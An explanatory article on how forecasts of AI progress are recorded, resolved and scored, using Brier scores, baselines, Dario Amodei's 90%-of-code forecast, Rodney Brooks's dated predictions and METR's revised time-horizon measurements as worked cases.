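# How Forecasts of AI Progress Are Verified

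## What it means to verify a forecast of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is a claim, made on a known date, about what AI systems or the companies that build them will have done by a later date. Researchers, companies and individuals publish forecasts of scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare their systems), company revenues, the year in which machines will match human workers, and sometimes a whole course of events. Verifying a forecast means comparing it with what happened and measuring how good it was. Most of the vocabulary of verification comes from meteorology. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by weather scientists, likens a forecast to an experiment, which is not complete until its result is known. According to the guide, people verify forecasts to see whether they are improving, to find out what goes wrong in them, and to compare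 forecasting methods.

Few old forecasts have been checked this way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and learned little. Forecasters had worded their claims too loosely to judge, or the data had gone missing. They rarely stated how confident they were, and the foundation seldom had a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. As far as it could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range forecasting studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

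### The five steps, on one invented forecast

Suppose that in January a forecaster writes, "An AI system will score 80% on this benchmark by 31 December, 70% likely." Verifying this forecast takes five steps.

Verifying a forecast first requires a dated record of its exact words, stored where the forecaster cannot quietly change them. The record must also specify the measure, the threshold and the source that will be used to judge the forecast. For a benchmark, this means naming the version and whose published table of results will be used. Open Philanthropy's collection includes a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. No one can grade it, because it is unclear whether a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else would count. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide concentration in 2000 at 380 parts per million, which anyone can check against the recorded figure.

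The forecaster also sets the deadline, 31 December, at the start. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast the same questions, sets separate dates for when a question opens, when forecasting closes and when the answer is expected, and uses Coordinated Universal Time if the author names no time zone. The exact wording can also matter. If a laboratory runs the test on 30 December and publishes 81% on 3 January, the result depends on whether the forecast was about reaching the score or publishing it. A forecast of this kind can come true in June but cannot fail before the end of December, which matters when reading an unfinished record.

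In the third step, someone, preferably not the forecaster, checks the named source and decides whether the forecast came true. This decision is called the resolution. For example, if the benchmark's public table shows a system at 83% on 12 November, the forecast came true. If the maintainers had withdrawn the benchmark in August, there would be nothing to check, and the fair thing to do would be to annul the forecast, which excludes it from scoring.

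Scoring turns the outcome and the stated 70% into a number. On the most common scale, explained below, 0 is perfect and the forecaster gets 0.09. If no system had reached 80%, the score would have been 0.49.

The last step is a report that covers more than this one success. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that scores on individual questions carry little information. Someone who guessed "99%" on a whim would have scored better here than the careful forecaster did. A usable report therefore includes all the forecasts made over the period, even those that failed, were annulled or are still open, together with the score a simple rule would have earned on the same questions.

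*The WGNE survey of verification methods for numerical prediction of weather elements* also lists five steps, though not the same five, and the first is choosing the observations to verify against. The record of an AI forecast should include that choice, because by December the forecaster may prefer one of several published scores.

### The forms a forecast takes

The benchmark example is the simplest kind. Published forecasts come in at least five forms:

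- An event by a date: "An AI system will score 80% on this benchmark by 31 December."
- An event no earlier than a date: the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists dexterous robot hands as generally available no earlier than 2030.
- A probability distribution over dates: in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert puts a 25% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, provided that it comes before 2100 at all.
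- A quantity on a date: the same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours.
- A narrative scenario: *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, tells a dated story of how AI systems might take over AI research.

A "no earlier than" forecast comes true if the development it describes doesn't happen before the stated date, so a forecaster can accumulate correct forecasts by choosing things that are hard to build. Those results may reflect good judgement, but only a comparison with the results of a simple rule can show whether they do.

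When a forecast is a probability distribution, the usual problem is careless quotation. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median arrival date of 2050. This implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though the figure is approximate because the medians of a group can't strictly be multiplied. Recording the forecast as "50% by 2050" misstates it by dropping the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

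A scenario is the hardest kind of forecast to grade because it combines many claims. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, all ten will happen only about one time in nine. Knowing that the scenario failed as a whole therefore tells us almost nothing about its author's judgement. The verifier has to split it into separate claims, each with its own deadline and test.

### The Brier score, base rates, baselines and calibration

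The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Here is the invented forecaster's record with two more forecasts added:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system scores 80% on the benchmark by 31 December | 70% | came true (1) | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
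| A certain AI company doubles its revenue this year | 90% | failed (0) | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| A certain country bans a certain model this year | 20% | did not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The sum is 0.94, so the average over the three questions is 0.31. That is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions, but one confident miss accounts for nearly all of the error.

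The squaring has a purpose. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts to suit the scoring and not the sky. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Take someone who believes that an event is 70% likely. Stating 70% earns 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Stating 100% for effect earns 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. Honesty is the best policy on this scale, at least for a forecaster who cares only about the average. (Brier's own formula adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so that his scores run from 0 to 2. One has to halve them before comparing them with modern ones.)

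His worked example also shows what a score means. A real forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale over ten forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the base rate, the share of comparable questions that turn out "yes", was 30%. Someone who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that base rate in advance, but someone who used a long-run average of, say, 20% would have scored 0.22. The forecaster did better than both, and so clearly knew something, at least on those ten occasions.

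A rule of this kind is a baseline, a simple procedure that forecasters should outscore before they are credited with skill. "Always 50%" and "always the base rate" are two baselines. For quantities, the usual ones are "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The choice of baseline matters in AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel on 20 April 2026 about the length of software task that AI models could complete, the best model stood at 1.5 hours. On 8 May the evaluation organisation METR, which runs the measurement, posted 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone could have beaten "nothing changes" on that question by guessing a somewhat larger number, so "the trend continues" was the fair baseline. On a question about new legislation, "nothing changes" may be hard to beat.

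A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the things they call 70% likely, about 70% happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten separate forecasts at 70% will still see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a person who says, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will land heads, and who can stay perfectly calibrated indefinitely by repeating that forecast. Brier, discussing a series of 85 rain forecasts, argued that even a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not make forecasts useful unless one also knows how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0 or 100%.

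Critics called Metaculus's record on yes/no questions about AI "near chance". In an older review of 64 such questions, Metaculus found a Brier score of 0.207 for its crowd (the median forecast, with recent forecasts counting for more) and 0.182 for a version that gave more weight to people with good records. Its staff pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average on questions whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. They also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the 64 questions, and it scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

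That result rules out "near chance" if chance means a coin flip. But it is limited evidence, because the review compared the crowd with "always 50%" and random guessing, the easiest baselines to beat. If, for example, only a quarter of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who answered 25% every time would have scored 0.19 and beaten the crowd. Metaculus was also grading its own forecasts, as one reader noted when asking for the data.

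### Who keeps the records

Metaculus is a good example of a platform that keeps a record of forecasts. It stores each forecast with the time it was made, and only its administrators may resolve a question, so forecasters do not decide whether their own forecasts were right.

Research institutes survey selected panels. The Forecasting Research Institute questions AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting records) every month. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades an earlier project by the institute, in which 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. Expert surveys include more people but ask less of each. AI Impacts publishes its survey answers without names, which protects the researchers who reply but prevents anyone from compiling their individual forecasting records.

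Scenario authors and individuals mostly grade their own forecasts. The AI Futures Project keeps revising its dates, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a revision from November 2026. Brooks reviews his predictions every 1 January. Self-grading has some value because the original predictions are public and a sceptic can regrade them, but this check works only if someone does it.

### Why AI is harder to verify than rain

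A rain forecast can be checked the next day with a rain gauge, but most AI forecasts take longer to come due, and the means of measuring the outcome can't be counted on to last until then. Forecasters also have no track record yet on the largest questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts necessarily lack one on AGI, so there is almost no way to check their calibration on it.

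The benchmark used to judge a forecast can also change while the forecast is open. Suppose the invented benchmark has 200 problems, and in October its maintainers find that 20 have faulty answers and issue a corrected set of 180. On 31 December the best system has solved 156 of the original 200, or 78%, so the forecast has failed. Six of the problems it got credit for were faulty, so on the corrected set it scores 150 out of 180, or 83%, and the forecast has come true. The JWGFVR guide allows verifiers to ignore errors in their observations when those errors are much smaller than the expected error of the forecast, but here they are large enough to change the result. Unless the record named a version in January, the judge has to choose one in the new year, already knowing whom each version favours.

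A benchmark can also stop being useful for verifying forecasts before the forecast date. The panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR's figure of 8 May was already close to that, with more than seven months to go. If progress overtakes a question this early, the question no longer separates good forecasters from lucky ones. The survey also stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last days could have seen METR's new figure first. Grading such a survey properly requires the date of each answer.

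Forecasts can also be hard to verify because their terms are unclear. There is no agreed test for AGI, for example. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey question required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page instead describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A system might well meet one description years before the other. The institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. This rule gives a definite answer, but it also means that the panelists are forecasting one another's opinions, which may change for reasons other than the technology.

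Finally, much of the evidence comes from the companies the forecasts are about. They run many of the tests, choose the settings and decide what to publish, and outsiders often have no other evidence. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* include three system cards (the reports a developer issues with a new model) for Anthropic's Claude models. A company's figures may be accurate, but the company has an interest in how they look. Forecasters can reduce this problem by naming an outside evaluator in the test, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with METR, but they then depend on that evaluator to keep measuring until the deadline.

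## Writing down the claim, the deadline and the test in advance

Many disputes over whether a forecast came true are about what the forecaster meant. Forecasters can prevent many of these disputes by filling in nine fields on the day of publication.

| Field | What to write down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | The sentence as spoken or written, hedges included | Paraphrases widen or narrow the claim, and people grade the paraphrase |
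| Publication date | The day the forecast became public | Nobody can turn "in six months" into a date, or tell what the forecaster already knew |
| Probability | A number | A miss at 55% looks the same as a miss at 95%, and no one can compute a Brier score |
| Deadline | A calendar date and a time zone | The forecast can stay open for ever |
| Measure | What to count, and over what period | Each side picks the quantity that suits it |
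| Threshold | A figure on that measure | Words like "small" or "most" fit almost any result |
| Source | The table or publication to consult, with its version | The judge can choose among several published figures |
| Judge | A named person or body | The forecaster decides by default |
| Fallback | A second source, or annulment | The judge has to improvise when the source disappears |

Most of the public forecasts graded in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lack several of the details needed to check them. OpenAI expected AI in 2026 to be capable of "very small discoveries", but set no threshold for what counts as one. The AI researcher François Chollet's forecast of when the AI bubble would burst was "What cannot go on forever eventually stops", which has no deadline. In 2024 Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year, but he named no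 measure. Taylor could grade this only as "mostly false", because AI systems are far better at some things than at others.

It is harder to notice when a forecast doesn't name the source that will be used to check it. One forecaster expected that by the third quarter of 2025, a model small enough to fit in 256 gigabytes of memory would perform at about the level of OpenAI's o3. Taylor checked this against scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The V3.1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored below o3. Its V3.2 model scored about the same as o3 but came out a quarter too late, so she marked the forecast "False, but close". The forecaster hadn't said which index to use, and another one might have put V3.1 level with o3.

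A claim that has no good measure can still be settled if the parties name a judge in advance. Two people in Taylor's collection bet $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, and they agreed to accept one mathematician's verdict at the deadline. "Interesting" is very vague, but the bet will still resolve if he is available and willing to answer. Without a named judge, an organiser may have to annul such a question. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a yearly forecasting contest, regretted that the 2025 contest had annulled a favourite question about AI and a Starbucks order, and blamed the difficulty of writing in all the "carve-outs and caveats".

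Some forecasters specify almost everything needed to check a forecast. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives an 85% probability that a frontier AI system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by the end of August 2026. This forecast includes a deadline, a measure, a threshold and a probability, but it doesn't specify whether a developer's own announcement of the score would count. Khoja took many of the questions from Manifold, a prediction market, and reworded some of them, so a ruling on Manifold won't always settle Khoja's version.

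### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about AI and jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

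Reports began to change the forecast's wording within days. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", which would include every student exercise and throwaway script. Ten months later, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported it as 90% of production code, meaning code that organisations put to use. Amodei said neither, so a verifier should grade the forecast as worded in the transcript.

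He also gave no probability for the coding forecast. He did say "70 or 80 percent" in the same conversation, but that was for his forecast that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. Applying that figure to the coding forecast would be inventing data, so the probability field stays blank and the forecast can't receive a Brier score.

The deadline is 10 September 2025, six months after the forecast of 10 March, because a person who says "three to six months" has allowed himself six. The lower bound of three months also implies that AI would not reach 90% before 10 June, and a careful record would enter that as a separate "no earlier than" claim. The twelve-month remark needs its own entry, due on 10 March 2026. Amodei said only that we "may" be in such a world by then and gave no probability, so nothing could prove the remark wrong.

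Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but code in general is a more natural reading than code at Anthropic. He was talking about employment across the economy, used programming as his example of an occupation, and went on to say that the same thing would happen in every industry. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably took him to mean code at Anthropic, and his phrase "what we are finding" gives that reading some support.

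It is also the reading that nobody can measure, because no one counts the world's code. A checkable entry therefore has to be narrower than what he said, and he would have had to agree to the narrowing at the time. It might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "I think we'll be there in three to six months", of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" |
| Publication date | 10 March 2025 |
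| Probability | For Amodei to supply |
| Deadline | 10 September 2025, end of day, Coordinated Universal Time |
| Measure | Of the lines of code that Anthropic added to its main code base in the 30 days up to the deadline, the share that an AI model wrote and no person rewrote |
| Threshold | 90% or more |
| Source | A figure that Anthropic publishes, with its counting method, by 10 December 2025 |
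| Judge | A named person outside Anthropic |
| Fallback | If Anthropic publishes no such figure, annul the forecast |

With no such entry, the verdict at the September deadline depends on the reading:

| Whose code counts | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | An estimate of about 40% | Failed |
| All code that reaches production | An estimate of 20% to 25% | Failed |
| All code at Anthropic | No published count; Amodei claimed 90% for many teams | Probably failed; annulled under the entry above |
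| Code from some teams at Anthropic | Amodei's own statement | Came true, if one takes his word for it |

The estimates in the top two rows come from The Information, which asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the forecast after the six months ended. Claude used industry surveys and graded the forecast F. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but even if the true share were twice the estimate, it would still be below 90%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026).

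The Anthropic readings depend largely on what Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in October 2025. He said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that the figure was not true of the company as a whole. If the leading teams were at about 90% and the others were lower, the average must have been under 90%.

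What counts as writing code also matters. Taylor marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. A short script can generate thousands of lines that no programmer would have typed. Drafting code is also different from finishing it. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote "or initially drafted" 90% of front-end code, the part of a program that users see.

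Anthropic's later figures are higher. In January 2026, Tech Newsday reported, the company said that Claude generated more than 90% of the software behind new versions of Claude. By the end of that month, Fortune reported claims of 100% AI-written code at both Anthropic and OpenAI. On the plain reading of what Amodei said, the 90% forecast still failed. Anthropic's figures came four months after its deadline and from the company itself, and the software behind new versions of Claude may not be all the code Anthropic writes. Someone could use these figures to call the forecast a success at Anthropic by quietly moving its deadline to the twelve-month date, March 2026.

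### Relative dates and late news

The verifier needs the publication date and a convention to turn a relative date into a deadline, and should write down both. "Within 18 months" runs from the day of publication, so a forecast published on 10 March 2025 falls due on 10 September 2026. "Next year" means the next calendar year, so Musk's 2024 forecast was due on 31 December 2025. "By this time next year" means the same day a year later. If a forecaster repeats "in six months" every few months, the verifier should add a new entry each time and keep the old ones, because otherwise the forecast never falls due.

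A deadline such as "by 2028" can be read in two ways that differ by a year. Rodney Brooks counts a "by 2018" prediction as right if the event happens at any time in 2018, while other people would take it to mean before 2018 begins.

Sorting forecasts by calendar year, as Taylor does, makes a long list readable but can hide what each forecast claims. Under 2026 she lists Mark Zuckerberg's guess that AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta within "12 to 18 months", and the entrepreneur Bindu Reddy's forecast that true AGI is "at least 18 months away". Zuckerberg's forecast has a deadline eighteen months after he spoke. Reddy's comes true if AGI does not arrive within eighteen months, but because it appears among things people expect in 2026, it is easy to misread as a prediction that AGI will arrive that year.

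A forecast needs a date for checking the result as well as a deadline, because the data may arrive after the deadline. Brooks (2026) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that American electric-car sales figures for the last quarter of a year take a couple of months to come in. A forecast about sales in 2025 therefore needs a deadline of 31 December and a later date, such as 31 March, for checking the figures. If it gives only the deadline, the judge must either rule on incomplete figures or wait indefinitely.

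Late reports may also leave the date of an event unclear. The January 2026 reports about Anthropic's code don't include the date when the share passed 90%, so a supporter of the forecast could argue that it happened in early September. The entry above therefore requires a figure covering a stated 30 days. Late news can also show that an apparent success wasn't one. The taxi company Cruise seemed to be running driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, until it admitted that people were intervening remotely a few percent of the time.

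### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Few people have kept a dated record of AI forecasts going as long as Brooks has. On 1 January 2018 Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, published three tables of predictions, on self-driving cars, on robotics and AI, and on human spaceflight. He complained that pundits pay no price for being wrong, and said that he wanted people to be able to hold him to his dates. The tables run to 1 January 2050, shortly after his 95th birthday, and he promised to keep reviewing them until then. He used three kinds of date:

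- BY a year: the event will happen by the end of that year.
- NET a year: "no earlier than" the start of that year.
- NIML, "not in my lifetime": the event will not happen before 2050.

He sometimes paired a NET date with a BY date to make a window, such as NET 2030 and BY 2040 for dexterous robot hands.

Brooks also expected arguments over definitions, because he had just had one on Twitter. He had written that people first reached the Moon without machine learning, and others replied that the spacecraft's tracking relied on Kalman filtering, a statistical method for estimating position from noisy measurements, which they counted as machine learning. So he defined some of his terms carefully. A flying car had to be able to drive anywhere an ordinary car can, and someone in office clothes with a few hours' training and no pilot's licence had to be able to take it 100 miles, much of the way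 in the air. Eight years later, companies were calling electric helicopters without wheels "flying cars", and he could rule them out using the definition he had published in advance.

He was less careful with "driverless". The 2018 tables don't say whether a taxi counts if someone can help it remotely when it gets into trouble. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) added that no one may operate the car remotely either. This was a fair clarification because no such service existed yet, but he made it a year after the forecast.

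A forecast of delay can be more likely to be right than other forecasts based on the same knowledge, simply because of the form of the claim. Suppose forecasters know that an invention is equally likely to arrive in any of the twenty years from 2020 to 2039. The forecast "no earlier than 2025" has a 75% chance of being right, compared with 30% for "by 2025" and 25% for "2025 to 2029".

A NET forecast also sets no latest date. It is equally correct if the event comes in 2025, in 2060 or never, so a recession, bankruptcy or cancelled subsidy that delays the event makes the forecast more likely to be correct, even if the forecaster didn't foresee it. Of the 53 dates in Brooks's original tables, 36 are NET and 6 are NIML, so about four in five benefit from delay. Ten are BY dates. The remaining one, "2025" for the deployment of a conversational agent with long-term memory, has no label. Brooks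 later treated it as a BY date and conceded that he had been too optimistic.

Brooks now considers his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036 because he framed them as "no earlier than" (NET) dates. He also predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 the share was under 8.5%, so the prediction is correct but was a poor guide to when sales would reach that level. He occasionally forgets what his own labels imply. He describes his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots on sale as "in real danger" because no laboratory has demonstrated one, although slow progress makes a NET date safe.

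In the first of his yearly reviews, Brooks marked accurate predictions green, those that were too pessimistic red and those that were too optimistic blue. He said he might later use a lighter blue for NET ("no earlier than") predictions that had turned green and then stayed unfulfilled for years. This would have helped readers tell good estimates from merely safe ones. Five predictions were green in that review, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) still listed the same five as green a year later.

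In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but where, in his view, the companies haven't delivered what they promised. It matters most for his prediction that no large American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, already runs a very similar service in San Francisco. Brooks doesn't accept it as driverless, because remote staff can step in, and he also says the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would. In a discussion of his review that month, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader thought his criteria so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet them, and another said that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a third-party platform.

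Independent copies can also reveal accidental changes. Brooks writes that he has not changed the text of the predictions, their dates or his original comments since 2018. But his 2026 tables date the first restricted driverless taxi service "no earlier than 2021", while the original post and the 2019 review both say "no earlier than 2022". This is probably a copying error, and he would count the prediction as correct under either date, but someone who used only the latest table would check the forecast against the wrong date.

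### Seven verdicts before their dates

In late July 2026, Brooks judged seven predictions before they were due. Three were "no earlier than" (NET) 2028 predictions, which were properly due at the end of 2027, so he was about seventeen months early on those. He was five months early on the other four.

| Prediction | Date | His reason for deciding early | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo expects to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 | Right |
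| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | No one has reliably demonstrated even one of the tasks | Right |
| Robots that carry parcels from the van into the house, in regular use | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Right |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027 | No city has considered it, except perhaps Singapore | Right |
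| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025, and manufacturers are cutting production | Right |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | No such flight to the space station in 2026; the man who paid for two of the three private flights now runs NASA | Right |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | One company is still building its new craft, and the other has paused flights for two years | Too optimistic |

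He relaxed the test for the taxi prediction, so that services with remote helpers now count, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. This makes the event more likely to happen and his prediction less likely to hold, which is the honourable way to change a test. He didn't relax the test for the 2032 prediction. If he had, that prediction would very probably have failed already, since his main objection to counting Waymo's San Francisco service is its remote helpers. A verifier who accepts a changed test has to apply it to every prediction that uses the same word.

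Brooks then retired the tables, saying that the remaining dates are sparse (nineteen predictions over more than two decades) and that much of the technology has gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will still mention each old prediction when its date comes up. He will also review five newer predictions about the decade to 2036, which are much looser. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", with no measure or threshold. Another makes the rate of human intervention the key metric for self-driving cars, without setting the rate that would count as success.

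A NET forecast can fail on any day before its date but can come true only when that date arrives, and a BY forecast is the reverse. Deciding early that an event won't happen by the forecast date therefore counts a NET forecast as correct and a BY forecast as wrong. All seven of Brooks's verdicts were of this kind, and six were in his favour because six of the predictions were NET. In his defence, he reviewed every open prediction dated before 2030 rather than picking convenient ones, and he marked the one BY prediction among them as a miss by the same reasoning.

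A verifier can fail a forecast before its deadline if no later result could make it right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* has an example from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A best score can only rise, so the verifier can already fail every forecast below 33%, but forecasts above it have to stay open.

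Brooks's electric-car verdict comes close to that standard. If electric cars made up 8% of sales in the first half of 2026, they would need about 52% in the second half to reach 30% for the year. He never said whether the 30% had to hold for a year, a quarter or a month, though the best quarter so far reached only 10.5%. The two robot verdicts are much weaker because they rely on the same judgement that produced the predictions in 2018. He infers from the lack of demonstrations that no one will deploy such robots by the end of 2027. He may well be right, but that outcome has not yet been observed.

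Even if each of the seven verdicts had only a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be about 30%. Brooks says that outside events usually delay new technology but sometimes speed it up. A fair procedure would label such verdicts provisional, leave them out of the score, and check each one again on its original date.

### A survey as a register: AI Digest, 2026

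Brooks wrote his own questions, chose his own dates and judges his own answers. A survey can give these jobs to different people. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited anyone to forecast benchmark scores, AI company revenues, uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work) and public opinion for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the exercise as pre-registration, a scientific term for stating what one expects before seeing the data. Everyone gets the same questions, so no one can choose wording that makes a forecast hard to prove wrong, though people may skip questions.

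The survey closed on Sunday 25 January 2026, "end of day anywhere on Earth". This usually means the end of the day in the last time zone, twelve hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). One reader asked whether it meant the first place where the day ends, which another identified as the Line Islands, fourteen hours ahead of UTC. The two deadlines are 26 hours apart. The difference hardly matters for a forecast about December, unless a company released a major model that weekend.

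The organisers also recorded when people answered. OpenAI's o3 model appeared while the previous year's survey was open, and of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 had answered before it appeared and 275 after. The AI Futures Project therefore quotes ranks within each group as well as overall. On 13 December 2024, a writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence registered answers to the survey's eleven questions: five on benchmarks, four on the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, one on revenue and one on how much the public cares about AI. A year later the organisers added the outcomes to the survey, so the writer could compare them with the stored answers instead of relying on memory.

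Judging was less clearly separated from forecasting. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided the outcomes of the 2025 survey and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. This kept him from gaining public credit from a favourable ruling, but a judge who has also entered forecasts still knows which ruling would favour them. The simplest remedy is to use a judge who does not forecast.

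## Deciding whether the forecast came true

Judging a well-written forecast usually takes a few minutes. It takes longer if someone has revised the measure, if one system has several scores, if the evidence is late or incomplete, or if there is nothing to look up.

### Revised measures

METR revised its time horizon twice in early 2026. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR gives the model a suite of tasks, each with a measured or estimated completion time for a skilled person, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the human time at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

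On 29 January, METR switched to a larger task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of an early GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. On 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep curves and so overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The fix cut the figures for recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

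Suppose someone had forecast that METR would measure a horizon of at least five hours by 31 December 2025. The longest horizon METR had reported by then was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Figure used | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Verdict on "at least five hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, as published in 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Failed |
| New suite, 29 January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | Came true |
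| New suite after the fix of 3 March | Between 4 h 16 min and 5 h 20 min, if the fix took off up to 20% | Could be either |

Judging by the original version uses tasks and a scale that the forecaster knew, and it prevents anyone from changing the target afterwards. But the original version may stop producing results. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has figures from the old method only for models up to November 2025. There is therefore no figure to check a forecast against if it concerns a 2026 model on the old scale. The corrected version is probably closer to what the forecaster cared about, but a judge who always waits for the latest correction may never reach a verdict, or may stop at a correction that suits them.

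How to treat a revised figure depends on what the revision changed. The March fix removed an error from the same measurement, so a judge can reasonably use the corrected figure if it appears before a cut-off date set in advance. The January change altered the tasks, and METR says this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. In that case the judge should use the old suite if it has a result, unless the forecaster agreed beforehand to accept a new one. The forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence did agree. Their median forecast for the longest horizon METR will have reported by the end of 2026 is 24 hours, and they note that METR would need new tasks to measure that accurately. If the two versions give different verdicts and the record has no rule for choosing between them, the judge should report both.

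Even without revisions, a time horizon near the threshold is weak evidence of whether the ability itself has passed it. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite ran from 170 to 729 minutes. A main author of the work, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate the precision of these figures. When METR recalculated the horizon of Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results made the fitted curve steeper. So the test should refer to the figure METR publishes, which a judge can look up.

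FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went through a larger correction. In June 2026 its maintainer, the research organisation Epoch AI, issued a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. If the seven missing problems had wrong answers in the key, for example, a perfect system could have scored at most 86% on the original tier. A judge who insisted on the version the forecaster named would then have to rule a forecast of 90% wrong, however good the system was.

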